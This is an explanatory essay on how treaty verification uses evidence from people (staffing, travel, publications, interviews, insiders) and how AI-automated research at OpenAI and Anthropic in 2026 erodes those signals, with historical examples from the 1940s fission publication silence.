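# How AI-run research weakens treaty monitoring based on people

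## How arms-control monitoring uses people as evidence

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is keeping it. It became a regular part of arms control during the Cold War, when neither side would give up weapons on the other's word. Much of the work deals with objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, now runs about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities and leaves cameras and seals in place between inspections.

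A weapons programme also needs staff, and monitors watch them too. Personnel-based monitoring is verification that uses evidence from people: how many work at a site, whom it hires, where they travel, what they publish, how they answer an inspector and what insiders choose to report. Proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow from this practice, but AI systems are taking on more of the research themselves, and they do not appear on payrolls or at border crossings.

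### The channels

Headcount and hiring give an idea of a programme's size and purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so its members exchange yearly declarations. According to the UN disarmament office's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), a state with a biodefence programme must report the total staff of each main facility, the split between soldiers and civilians, the numbers of scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff, and the scientific disciplines among them. The guide's sample return, adapted from a German one, covers the armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich, which had 65 staff, 21 of them scientists and 38 technicians, in 1,325 square metres of laboratory. Other governments can compare such figures with the previous year's and ask why a staff has doubled or why a vaccine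 institute needs specialists in aerosols. The declarations are weak evidence on their own, because participation has been low and no inspectors visit to check the numbers.

Monitors can follow the spread of skills by tracking where specialists travel. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives more weight to the movement of skilled people than to the movement of papers. For example, laboratories that wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, needed somebody who had trained at Berkeley. A monitor who knows this will check visas and guest lists, and will notice when a specialist stops attending conferences.

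Publications show what a country's scientists can do and with whom they work. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts at the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, systematically use papers and patents to judge the technology available to a state, forecast its next steps and map research collaborations within and across borders. The analysts then compare their findings with what the state has declared. Patents are useful as an early sign because companies often file them before they publish anything else. A halt in publishing can also be informative, because a group that stops after publishing steadily may have lost its funding or begun work that it cannot discuss.

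Interviews test whether the people at a site can account for what the site does. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors the right to interview any facility personnel to establish relevant facts. However, representatives of the inspected state sit in on the interview and may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes to the state in writing, so a hard question for a chemist can end up with an official instead. If the state refuses to allow an answer, inspectors can note the refusal in their report.

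Insiders can report what outsiders cannot see, including the existence of a hidden site. In June 1945, weeks before the first test of the plutonium bomb, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it (MacKenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). Fuchs was a spy and no treaty was in force, but the case shows how much one well-placed person can reveal about a secret programme. A whistleblower programme would make limited disclosures of this kind lawful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes confidential reports to the verifier, regular meetings in person so that an employer cannot cut staff off, and perhaps financial rewards. It describes such programmes as simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness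 is unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. The paper also counts spying by national intelligence agencies as a personnel-based layer of verification, and notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from those agencies rather than through its own work.

### Why people carry evidence

Monitoring can use people as evidence partly because large groups find it hard to collude without a leak, and AI development has involved large groups. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out some people who would notice violations, such as data-centre builders.

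The more members a secret project has, the more likely it is that at least one will talk. As a rough calculation, suppose each member has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks that year is about 94% with 287 members and about 18% with 20. Real people are neither identical nor independent, and a state that needed only 20 would choose the most loyal and watch them closely, which would lower the 18% figure further.

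Arms-control monitoring also looks at people because they hold skill that exists nowhere else. Tacit knowledge is skill that people hold through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Most cyclists, for example, can ride but could not explain how. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapons design ceases and no new generation learns from the old one, the skill dies with its holders, and a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would almost have to reinvent them.

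Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence concerns attempts to copy the American bomb. Soviet designers had Fuchs's description of it, some of the best physicists in Europe and Stalin's full backing, yet they took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans and arrived at a significantly different design, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original. Half a century later, the American laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement, and the United States had no more than a few dozen designers with full experience.

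The copying cases do not isolate tacit knowledge very well. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort, so some of the four years had nothing to do with design skill. A well-known experiment is also evidence against the need for tacit knowledge. The Livermore weapons laboratory gave three young physicists with no weapons background access only to unclassified material, and they produced a credible bomb design, according to the magazine Nautilus. But they had only a design on paper, which is roughly what the Soviet Union already had in June 1945. MacKenzie and Spinardi also allow that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. The evidence still supports the modest claim that, even with a design from a library, building a dependable weapon takes people who have learned by doing.

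The modest claim is enough for a monitor. Physics Today quotes the same two scholars' definition of explicit knowledge as knowledge that can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge can't be passed on this way, so a state that lacks it has to train people, hire them or bring them in from abroad, and each of those takes time and leaves traces. A trained AI model complicates the distinction because its weights, the numbers that make up the model, can be copied like any file. Whoever copies them gets whatever research skill the model has, even if nobody could have written that skill down.

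### How much a signal is worth

Scientists stop publishing, change jobs and turn down invitations for many innocent reasons. A monitor therefore needs to know each signal's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the signal appears when a party is cheating than when it is complying.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a party is cheating. Among 1,000 such parties, 100 would be cheating and 900 complying. The verifier then learns that specialists at the party's laboratory have stopped publishing. If 80% of cheaters and 5% of compliers show this signal, its likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. The signal would appear in 80 cheaters and 45 compliers, so the chance that the party is cheating is now 80 out of 125, or 64%.

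Now suppose that honest laboratories also start keeping their results to themselves, for commercial reasons, and 60% of them show the signal. The cheaters behave as before, so 80 of them still show it, alongside 540 compliers. The chance that a laboratory showing the signal is cheating falls to 80 out of 620, about 13%, barely above the verifier's starting estimate.

A signal can also fail because cheaters stop giving it. If only 10% of cheaters show it, against 5% of compliers, seeing it raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 18%. The greater loss is in reassurance, because when few cheaters show a signal, its absence is almost no evidence of compliance.

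| Cheaters who show the signal | Compliers who show it | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion if it appears | Suspicion if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% | 2% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 2 | 18% | just under 10% |

Weak signals can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Two independent signals with a ratio of 4 are together worth as much as one with a ratio of 16. But if a company stops hiring and stops publishing because of a single business decision, a verifier who counts these as two independent signals overestimates the evidence and risks accusing the wrong people.

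### Declared organisations and covert projects

The channels a verifier can use depend on whether it knows where to look. A declared organisation is a laboratory or company that verifiers know about and that accepts monitoring. It can report staff numbers and make its people available for questions. A covert project is a forbidden programme that the cheating party hides, so it reports nothing. Verifiers can still use insiders, spies and indirect traces, such as a specialist who has stopped publishing, to detect a covert project.

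Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) often cannot confirm that a state has declared all its nuclear material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For 61, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. Such evaluations can take many years. In 2025 the head of the IAEA reported that the agency had concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had belonged to a structured nuclear programme, which Iran had carried on until the early 2000s.

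To look for undeclared activity, the IAEA combines extra access in the field with the collection and analysis of information at headquarters, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Some treaties go further and allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of any site that another party names, declared or not. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, observe that states tend not to invoke this right when the suspected state has a great power as its patron.

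In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The agency sorts its information into what a state reports, what inspectors collect and everything else, and it checks each stream against the others. Krawec's favourite candidate for copying is a database from the third stream. Twice a day, it automatically gathers news, government publications, social media posts and scientific articles and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Krawec rates an AI version highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware gets a low feasibility rating because it would require an authority with the power to demand it.

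Much of the AI database would record people's work through their papers, conference proceedings, collaborations and patents. Its value therefore depends on people in AI research continuing to leave such a record. The comparison with nuclear inspection has other weak points. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997.

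### Limits on chips and limits on research

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements start from hardware. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that chips are easier to control than AI's other inputs, data and algorithms, because chips are physical. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that data centres and their power sources are visible from outside. Once a verifier has identified them, an agreement could require their operators to hand over logs of how they used the machines. A verifier could rely largely on this evidence to check compliance with a cap on the size of training runs.

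Monitoring chips alone could not verify a limit on restricted research, meaning research that an agreement forbids, such as work that advances frontier AI capabilities. A better training method may begin as an idea, a few pages of code and some experiments on a modest number of chips, and from the outside those experiments look much like permitted work. Baker and colleagues confine their hardware proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, far above that scale. Yet small experiments can weaken limits on large training runs, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. A cap that was strict when the parties signed it therefore becomes looser each year. To prevent this, verifiers have to find out who is working on better methods, so they again need evidence from hiring, travel, papers, interviews and insiders.

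Research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research, from single tasks to whole projects, could affect all of these sources of evidence. Baker and colleagues expect it to reduce the number of people AI development needs and so make personnel-based monitoring less effective, though they think managers, data-centre staff and human overseers may remain. It could also make signals at declared organisations less reliable, because an honest company that hands work to AI may stop hiring for the same reason as a dishonest one. Some evidence would come from hardware instead, because AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor, need chips to run on. It is unclear which evidence from people could still distinguish a cheating party from a complying one once AI systems do most of the research and hold most of the know-how.

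## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: research output and researcher headcount

In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published figures on how much of their own research AI does. Under an agreement on AI research, both would be declared organisations, so a verifier could ask how many researchers they employ. But the figures suggest that even an honest answer would reveal little about how much research they do.

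### How OpenAI measured its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one AI agent, and the total includes agents started by other agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives this as 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, which is possible because one researcher can run several agents at once. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time, so the ratio at least tripled in about three months.

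Running time measures activity, so eight hours counts as one agent-workday whether the agent pursues a dead end or finishes a week's work. OpenAI's count of researchers is also imprecise because it includes everyone in the research organisation, even those who build infrastructure or manage projects. The company's usage data cover most agent use but not all.

OpenAI also tried to measure whether the agents succeed. For the September report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. OpenAI published a second report on 18 November under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimates in the update that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours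 without anyone stepping in during October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Researchers decide which tasks to delegate, so some of this rise may come from better choices of task instead of better agents. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

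Spending on agents has grown even faster than their running time. OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use at more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Over 250 working days, the October rate would come to $600,000, or 60% of the cost of a researcher whose annual pay and benefits total $1 million. OpenAI based its figures on the list prices that outside customers pay, so its own costs are probably lower.

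### How Anthropic rated Claude's share of the work

In September, Anthropic instead estimated what share of all its AI research and development Claude carries out. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The estimate uses the research group Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. From AL1 to AL3, it assists people or collaborates with them. At AL4, AI leads, completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no human involvement. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none was fully autonomous.

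*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much they use AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. The Rundown AI notes that the index gives more weight to tasks that take up more human working time.

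A second Claude may make the same mistakes as the first, so it is not an independent check. People could re-rate a random sample of the tasks to measure how often the model is wrong. The jump from under 1% to 26% also depends partly on where the scale's cutoffs fall. If Claude used to do slightly less than half of many tasks and now does slightly more, a small change in working practice would produce a large change in the share of tasks that Claude leads.

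Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. Anthropic's figure is a share of all research work, including work that nobody would think of handing over to AI, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

### What people still do

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

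The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November update criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's newest models, and credited them to people. They said the coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

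Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* similarly describes people's remaining advantage as research taste, meaning knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tested part of this by collecting 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an investigation down a wrong path. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred Claude's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The test shows improvement in a skill that the company still assigns to people, but not that Claude has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement.

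People also supervise the agents and approve what they do. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. But machines do most of the checking too. Each week an automated system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agents' work, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer.

The people who set priorities and approve results know what a project is for, so they are worth interviewing in an inspection, but they may know less than before about what their colleagues are doing. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell. An Anthropic employee said that requests for help with a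 script used to create "a little mutual awareness" between colleagues. Neither company measured how much its staff know about one another's work, but colleagues don't hear about requests that go to an agent instead. A laboratory could therefore keep all its researchers and still have fewer potential witnesses to any one project.

### The same headcount with different amounts of research

Take a laboratory with 1,000 researchers whose agents run for 3,100 agent-workdays a day, which is OpenAI's ratio from mid-August. How much research effort this amounts to depends on what an agent-workday is worth:

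effective effort = researchers + (agent-workdays × value of one agent-workday in human workdays)

The laboratory has the effective effort of 1,310 researchers if an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human workday, and 4,100 if it is worth a whole one. An inspector who counts staff finds 1,000 people in both cases. By October, OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher a day, which widens the range further.

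| Value of an agent-workday | Staff the inspector counts | Effective effort at 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher | Effective effort at 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 human workdays | 1,000 | 1,310 | 1,570 |
| 0.4 human workdays | 1,000 | 2,240 | 3,280 |
| 1 human workday | 1,000 | 4,100 | 6,700 |

Evidence from the two companies supports values across much of this range. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If that is the break-even point, 600 researchers with agents do as much as 1,000 without them. At the October ratio, those 600 would have 3,420 agent-workdays a day. These would replace the work of 400 people, so each agent-workday would be worth about 0.12 human workdays.

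One of Anthropic's experiments gives a higher figure. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They achieved about four times the result in ten times the workdays, so each agent-workday was worth roughly 0.4 human workdays. The estimate is crude because the last part of a gap may be harder to close than the first. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

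Anthropic's staff gave the highest estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. That would give 1,000 researchers the effective effort of 4,000. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Surveys of this kind may also be unreliable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and their risks, found that a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

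The formula simplifies by treating people and agents as interchangeable. An agent's value to a researcher may range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on whether the researcher has a good question. The value also changes with each new model, so a verifier who estimated it in March could not rely on that estimate in October.

Headcount can become a poor measure of research output even if the number of researchers does not fall. OpenAI's September report gives the ratio of agents' time to staff time but not the number of staff, so a reader cannot calculate the company's total effort or tell whether its research staff grew or shrank. Output per person is still enough to show that headcount no longer tracks output. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in May Claude wrote more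 than 80% of the code merged. Anthropic's total code output would have stayed level only if the company had cut seven out of every eight engineers.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The same objection applies to OpenAI's count of experiments per experimenter, which reached a record in August while the company's computing power was also growing. Even if the real gain were only twofold, a verifier who assumed that research grows in proportion to staff would underestimate research output by half.

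### Headcount and spending as measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., March 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside groups could track. One is the number of AI researchers by team and seniority, excluding business staff and people who build products with existing models. The paper pairs headcount with the spread of researchers' performance because good AI tools could widen the gap between those who use them well and those who do not. Salaries or computing budgets might indicate this spread.

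Headcount is practical to track because personnel departments already hold the records, and outsiders can estimate some of the numbers from sites such as LinkedIn. A falling headcount could mean that AI has taken over research work, but Chan and colleagues point out that funding, the labour market or a change of strategy can also change headcount. They also expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. As long as some necessary task still depends on people, such as setting the direction of research, a company may keep its staff or even hire more. Headcount could then stay high until the last such task is automated, by which time a verifier would have missed nearly all of the shift to AI.

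Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the capital share of spending, which is the cost of computing for research and development as a percentage of all spending on research and development:

capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, computing should account for more of total spending and salaries for less. Companies already keep the accounts needed to calculate this split, and disclosing it would reveal less about their methods than a full breakdown of how they use their chips.

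The weakness is that the capital share also rises when a company trains larger models. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on researchers and $4 billion on computing, of which $3.5 billion goes on training and experiments and $0.5 billion on running its own research agents. Its capital share is 80%. The next year it spends $5 billion more on computing. The share rises to 90% whether the extra money goes on a giant training run or on agents. At constant prices, spending it all on agents would give the laboratory eleven times as much agent labour as before, while spending it all on the training run would add none. Waste and changes in chip prices can also move the share.

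To tell these cases apart, a verifier needs another of the paper's metrics, how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal use of agents and serving customers. A shift towards internal agents, especially relative to the computing power that serves customers, would suggest automation. But Chan and colleagues rate this information as highly sensitive, because rivals could learn from it how large a company's resources are and how productively the company uses them. They suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Such totals would help a government follow the trend, but a treaty verifier needs to know what a particular company is doing.

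These figures would come mainly from the companies, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. An agreement that restricted research would strengthen that motive. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations check the numbers or collect the data themselves.

### How much faster research has become

METR, an outside organisation with a high degree of access to Anthropic, has tried to check the effect of automation there. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

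This is much less than the eightfold rise in code and less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported, but it is still a large effect if METR has the cause right. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and progress on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. METR (2026) had explained in a July note that the cause is hard to establish because an evaluator must also estimate how much progress is due to human researchers and to computing power for training. Such measurements also come late, since the gains become visible only once a new model has them.

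METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the evidence for them. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could see much that cannot be learned from a staff count, but a foreign government that received only their conclusions would have to trust those conclusions.

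A more basic reason to expect a limited speed-up is that experiments need chips as well as labour. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week but only enough staff to prepare 50. Agents that quadruple its labour would let it prepare 200, but it could still run only 100, so its research output would only double. OpenAI says computing power is a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and Anthropic accepts that shortages of chips or energy could slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu, who argue that computing power and intellectual labour are complements in frontier experiments, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who go further and argue that automating AI research would probably not speed up AI progress by itself. Chan and colleagues still consider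 at least some speed-up plausible.

A shortage of chips would make hardware records more useful to a verifier, but not headcount. The laboratory in the example could dismiss half its researchers, along with their agents, and still run 100 experiments a week.

Research can also change while total computing power stays about the same, as happened at OpenAI in August. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. The following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, and researchers told OpenAI they had found other uses for the chips. An inspector who counted the staff and the chips in use before and after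 the restriction would probably have recorded almost no change.

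## American physicists stop publishing, 1940 to 1942

A laboratory can keep its headcount secret, but anyone can read the papers it publishes and notice when they stop. In 1942 a Soviet physicist saw that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals and correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Whether a monitor could draw a similar conclusion about an AI laboratory depends on why the missing papers were informative in the 1940s.

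### How the physicists agreed to withhold papers

In January 1939, physicists in America heard that a uranium nucleus could split, or fission, when a neutron struck it. They saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the splits could multiply in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep fission results from Nazi Germany. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

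The plan nearly worked. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first suggested secrecy, but in March 1939 he agreed to delay the group's papers. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because they believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding, and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. In April they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The paper helped start official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and the Columbia group also published its results.

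American physicists went on publishing for about another year, with a few exceptions. In February 1940 Szilard (1940) sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor, but told the editor that the subject bore on national defence and that someone should first make inquiries in Washington. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but gave way when a senior colleague also asked. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and chose a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

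Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, formalised these private favours in the spring of 1940. Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's first public account of the bomb project. Journal editors who were unsure whether to print a paper on uranium sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small committee and then told the editors its decision. The scheme was voluntary, and within a few weeks it covered all American fission research. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review* received papers on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941 but did not publish them until after the war.

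TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. It added that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little new research was free of secrecy. Readers of the American press could therefore learn that scientists were withholding results, but not which results or why.

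### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

In 1940, Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without being hit by a neutron. The German invasion of June 1941 halted most Soviet nuclear research, and Flyorov joined the armed forces and trained as an aircraft engineer. When he later saw foreign journals, he found that the nuclear papers had disappeared, along with the names of the physicists who used to write them. He may also have noticed that no Americans had responded to his own discovery. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes an account in which this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed. The blog also points to the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Hitler as a political explanation for the lack of response.

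Flyorov wrote first to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. He got no reply, so in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart nuclear research. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

By then the Soviet government had far better information. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent passed on the report, which reached Moscow that October, six months before Flyorov's letter. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that the government did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected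 that the British had planted the document. Reports of German work on a bomb then arrived by another route. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to investigate whether a uranium bomb was feasible.

Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, credit the intelligence reports with raising the Kremlin's interest. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995), found it unclear whether Flyorov's letter alone would have made a difference. Some evidence suggests that his campaign helped. Flyorov also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, an official responsible for science, who confirmed receiving the letter and joined the physicist Abram Ioffe in proposing a nuclear programme that September. But the order might well have come without Flyorov, and the project stayed small even after the order, until the bombing of Hiroshima.

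The missing papers could have been most useful for checking the spies' reports. Beria worried that Britain had forged a document, but Britain could hardly have arranged for American physicists to stop publishing more than a year before the document reached Moscow. The published histories do not show Beria making that comparison. The missing papers suggested that a project existed, while the MAUD report gave the amount of uranium and a method of enriching it.

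Flyorov's conclusion was also right partly because of when he drew it. Anyone who had inferred a large bomb project from the same silence in the summer of 1941 would have been wrong. Smyth records that by November 1941, well over a year after Breit's committee began work, the United States had approved only sixteen uranium projects, worth about $300,000. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars. Smyth adds that war work of all kinds soon absorbed most American physicists, until hardly any papers reached the committee. Washington decided to expand the uranium programme only in December 1941.

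### Peierls and the German lecture lists

Peierls drew the opposite inference during the war. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch, both refugees working in Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb needed kilograms of uranium instead of tons, and they feared that German physicists had reached the same result. German universities still published lists of their physics lectures, so Peierls checked who was teaching what. Most of the physicists were teaching their usual courses in their usual posts. He concluded that Germany had no crash bomb programme, because one would have pulled them away.

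He was right about the scale. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project involved about 1,000 people, and says that Germany essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb. But Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a history written for the CIA, that the project was only just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended. A professor can give two lectures a week and work on uranium the rest of the time. The lecture lists were therefore good evidence against a programme on the American scale, but poor evidence against one that needed only part of a few physicists' time.

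### Tracing scientists who disappeared

Lowenhaupt's history mainly covers the years after the war, when American and British intelligence tried to work out the Soviet programme from the German scientists who had joined it. In June 1945 the British learned that Nikolaus Riehl, an expert in making uranium metal, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Gustav Hertz, who had discovered a method of separating uranium isotopes, followed. Because these people were well known, their specialities gave some idea of what the programme needed.

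The disappearances were hard to interpret because the Soviet Union was recruiting many hundreds of German and Austrian specialists for all sorts of programmes. It was not clear until the end of 1945 that well over a hundred technicians had gathered around a few atomic scientists. The names also did not show where these people were working, so analysts relied largely on letters home to locate them. In 1951 British analysts compared the weather described in one group's letters with Soviet weather charts. Using this and an account of a train journey, they placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, the site of the reactor that had made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Before that bomb was tested in August 1949, tracing the specialists had not shown the Americans how far Soviet plutonium production had come, and the test surprised them.

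### Why the silence was informative

Flyorov could learn something from missing papers because physicists normally published at once. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, and even Szilard's plan let authors keep their claim to a discovery. The field was also small. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing experiments to look for the neutrons released by fission, although Fermi and the French team assumed that laboratories everywhere were doing so. When so few groups can do an experiment, a specialist notices if one of them stops publishing.

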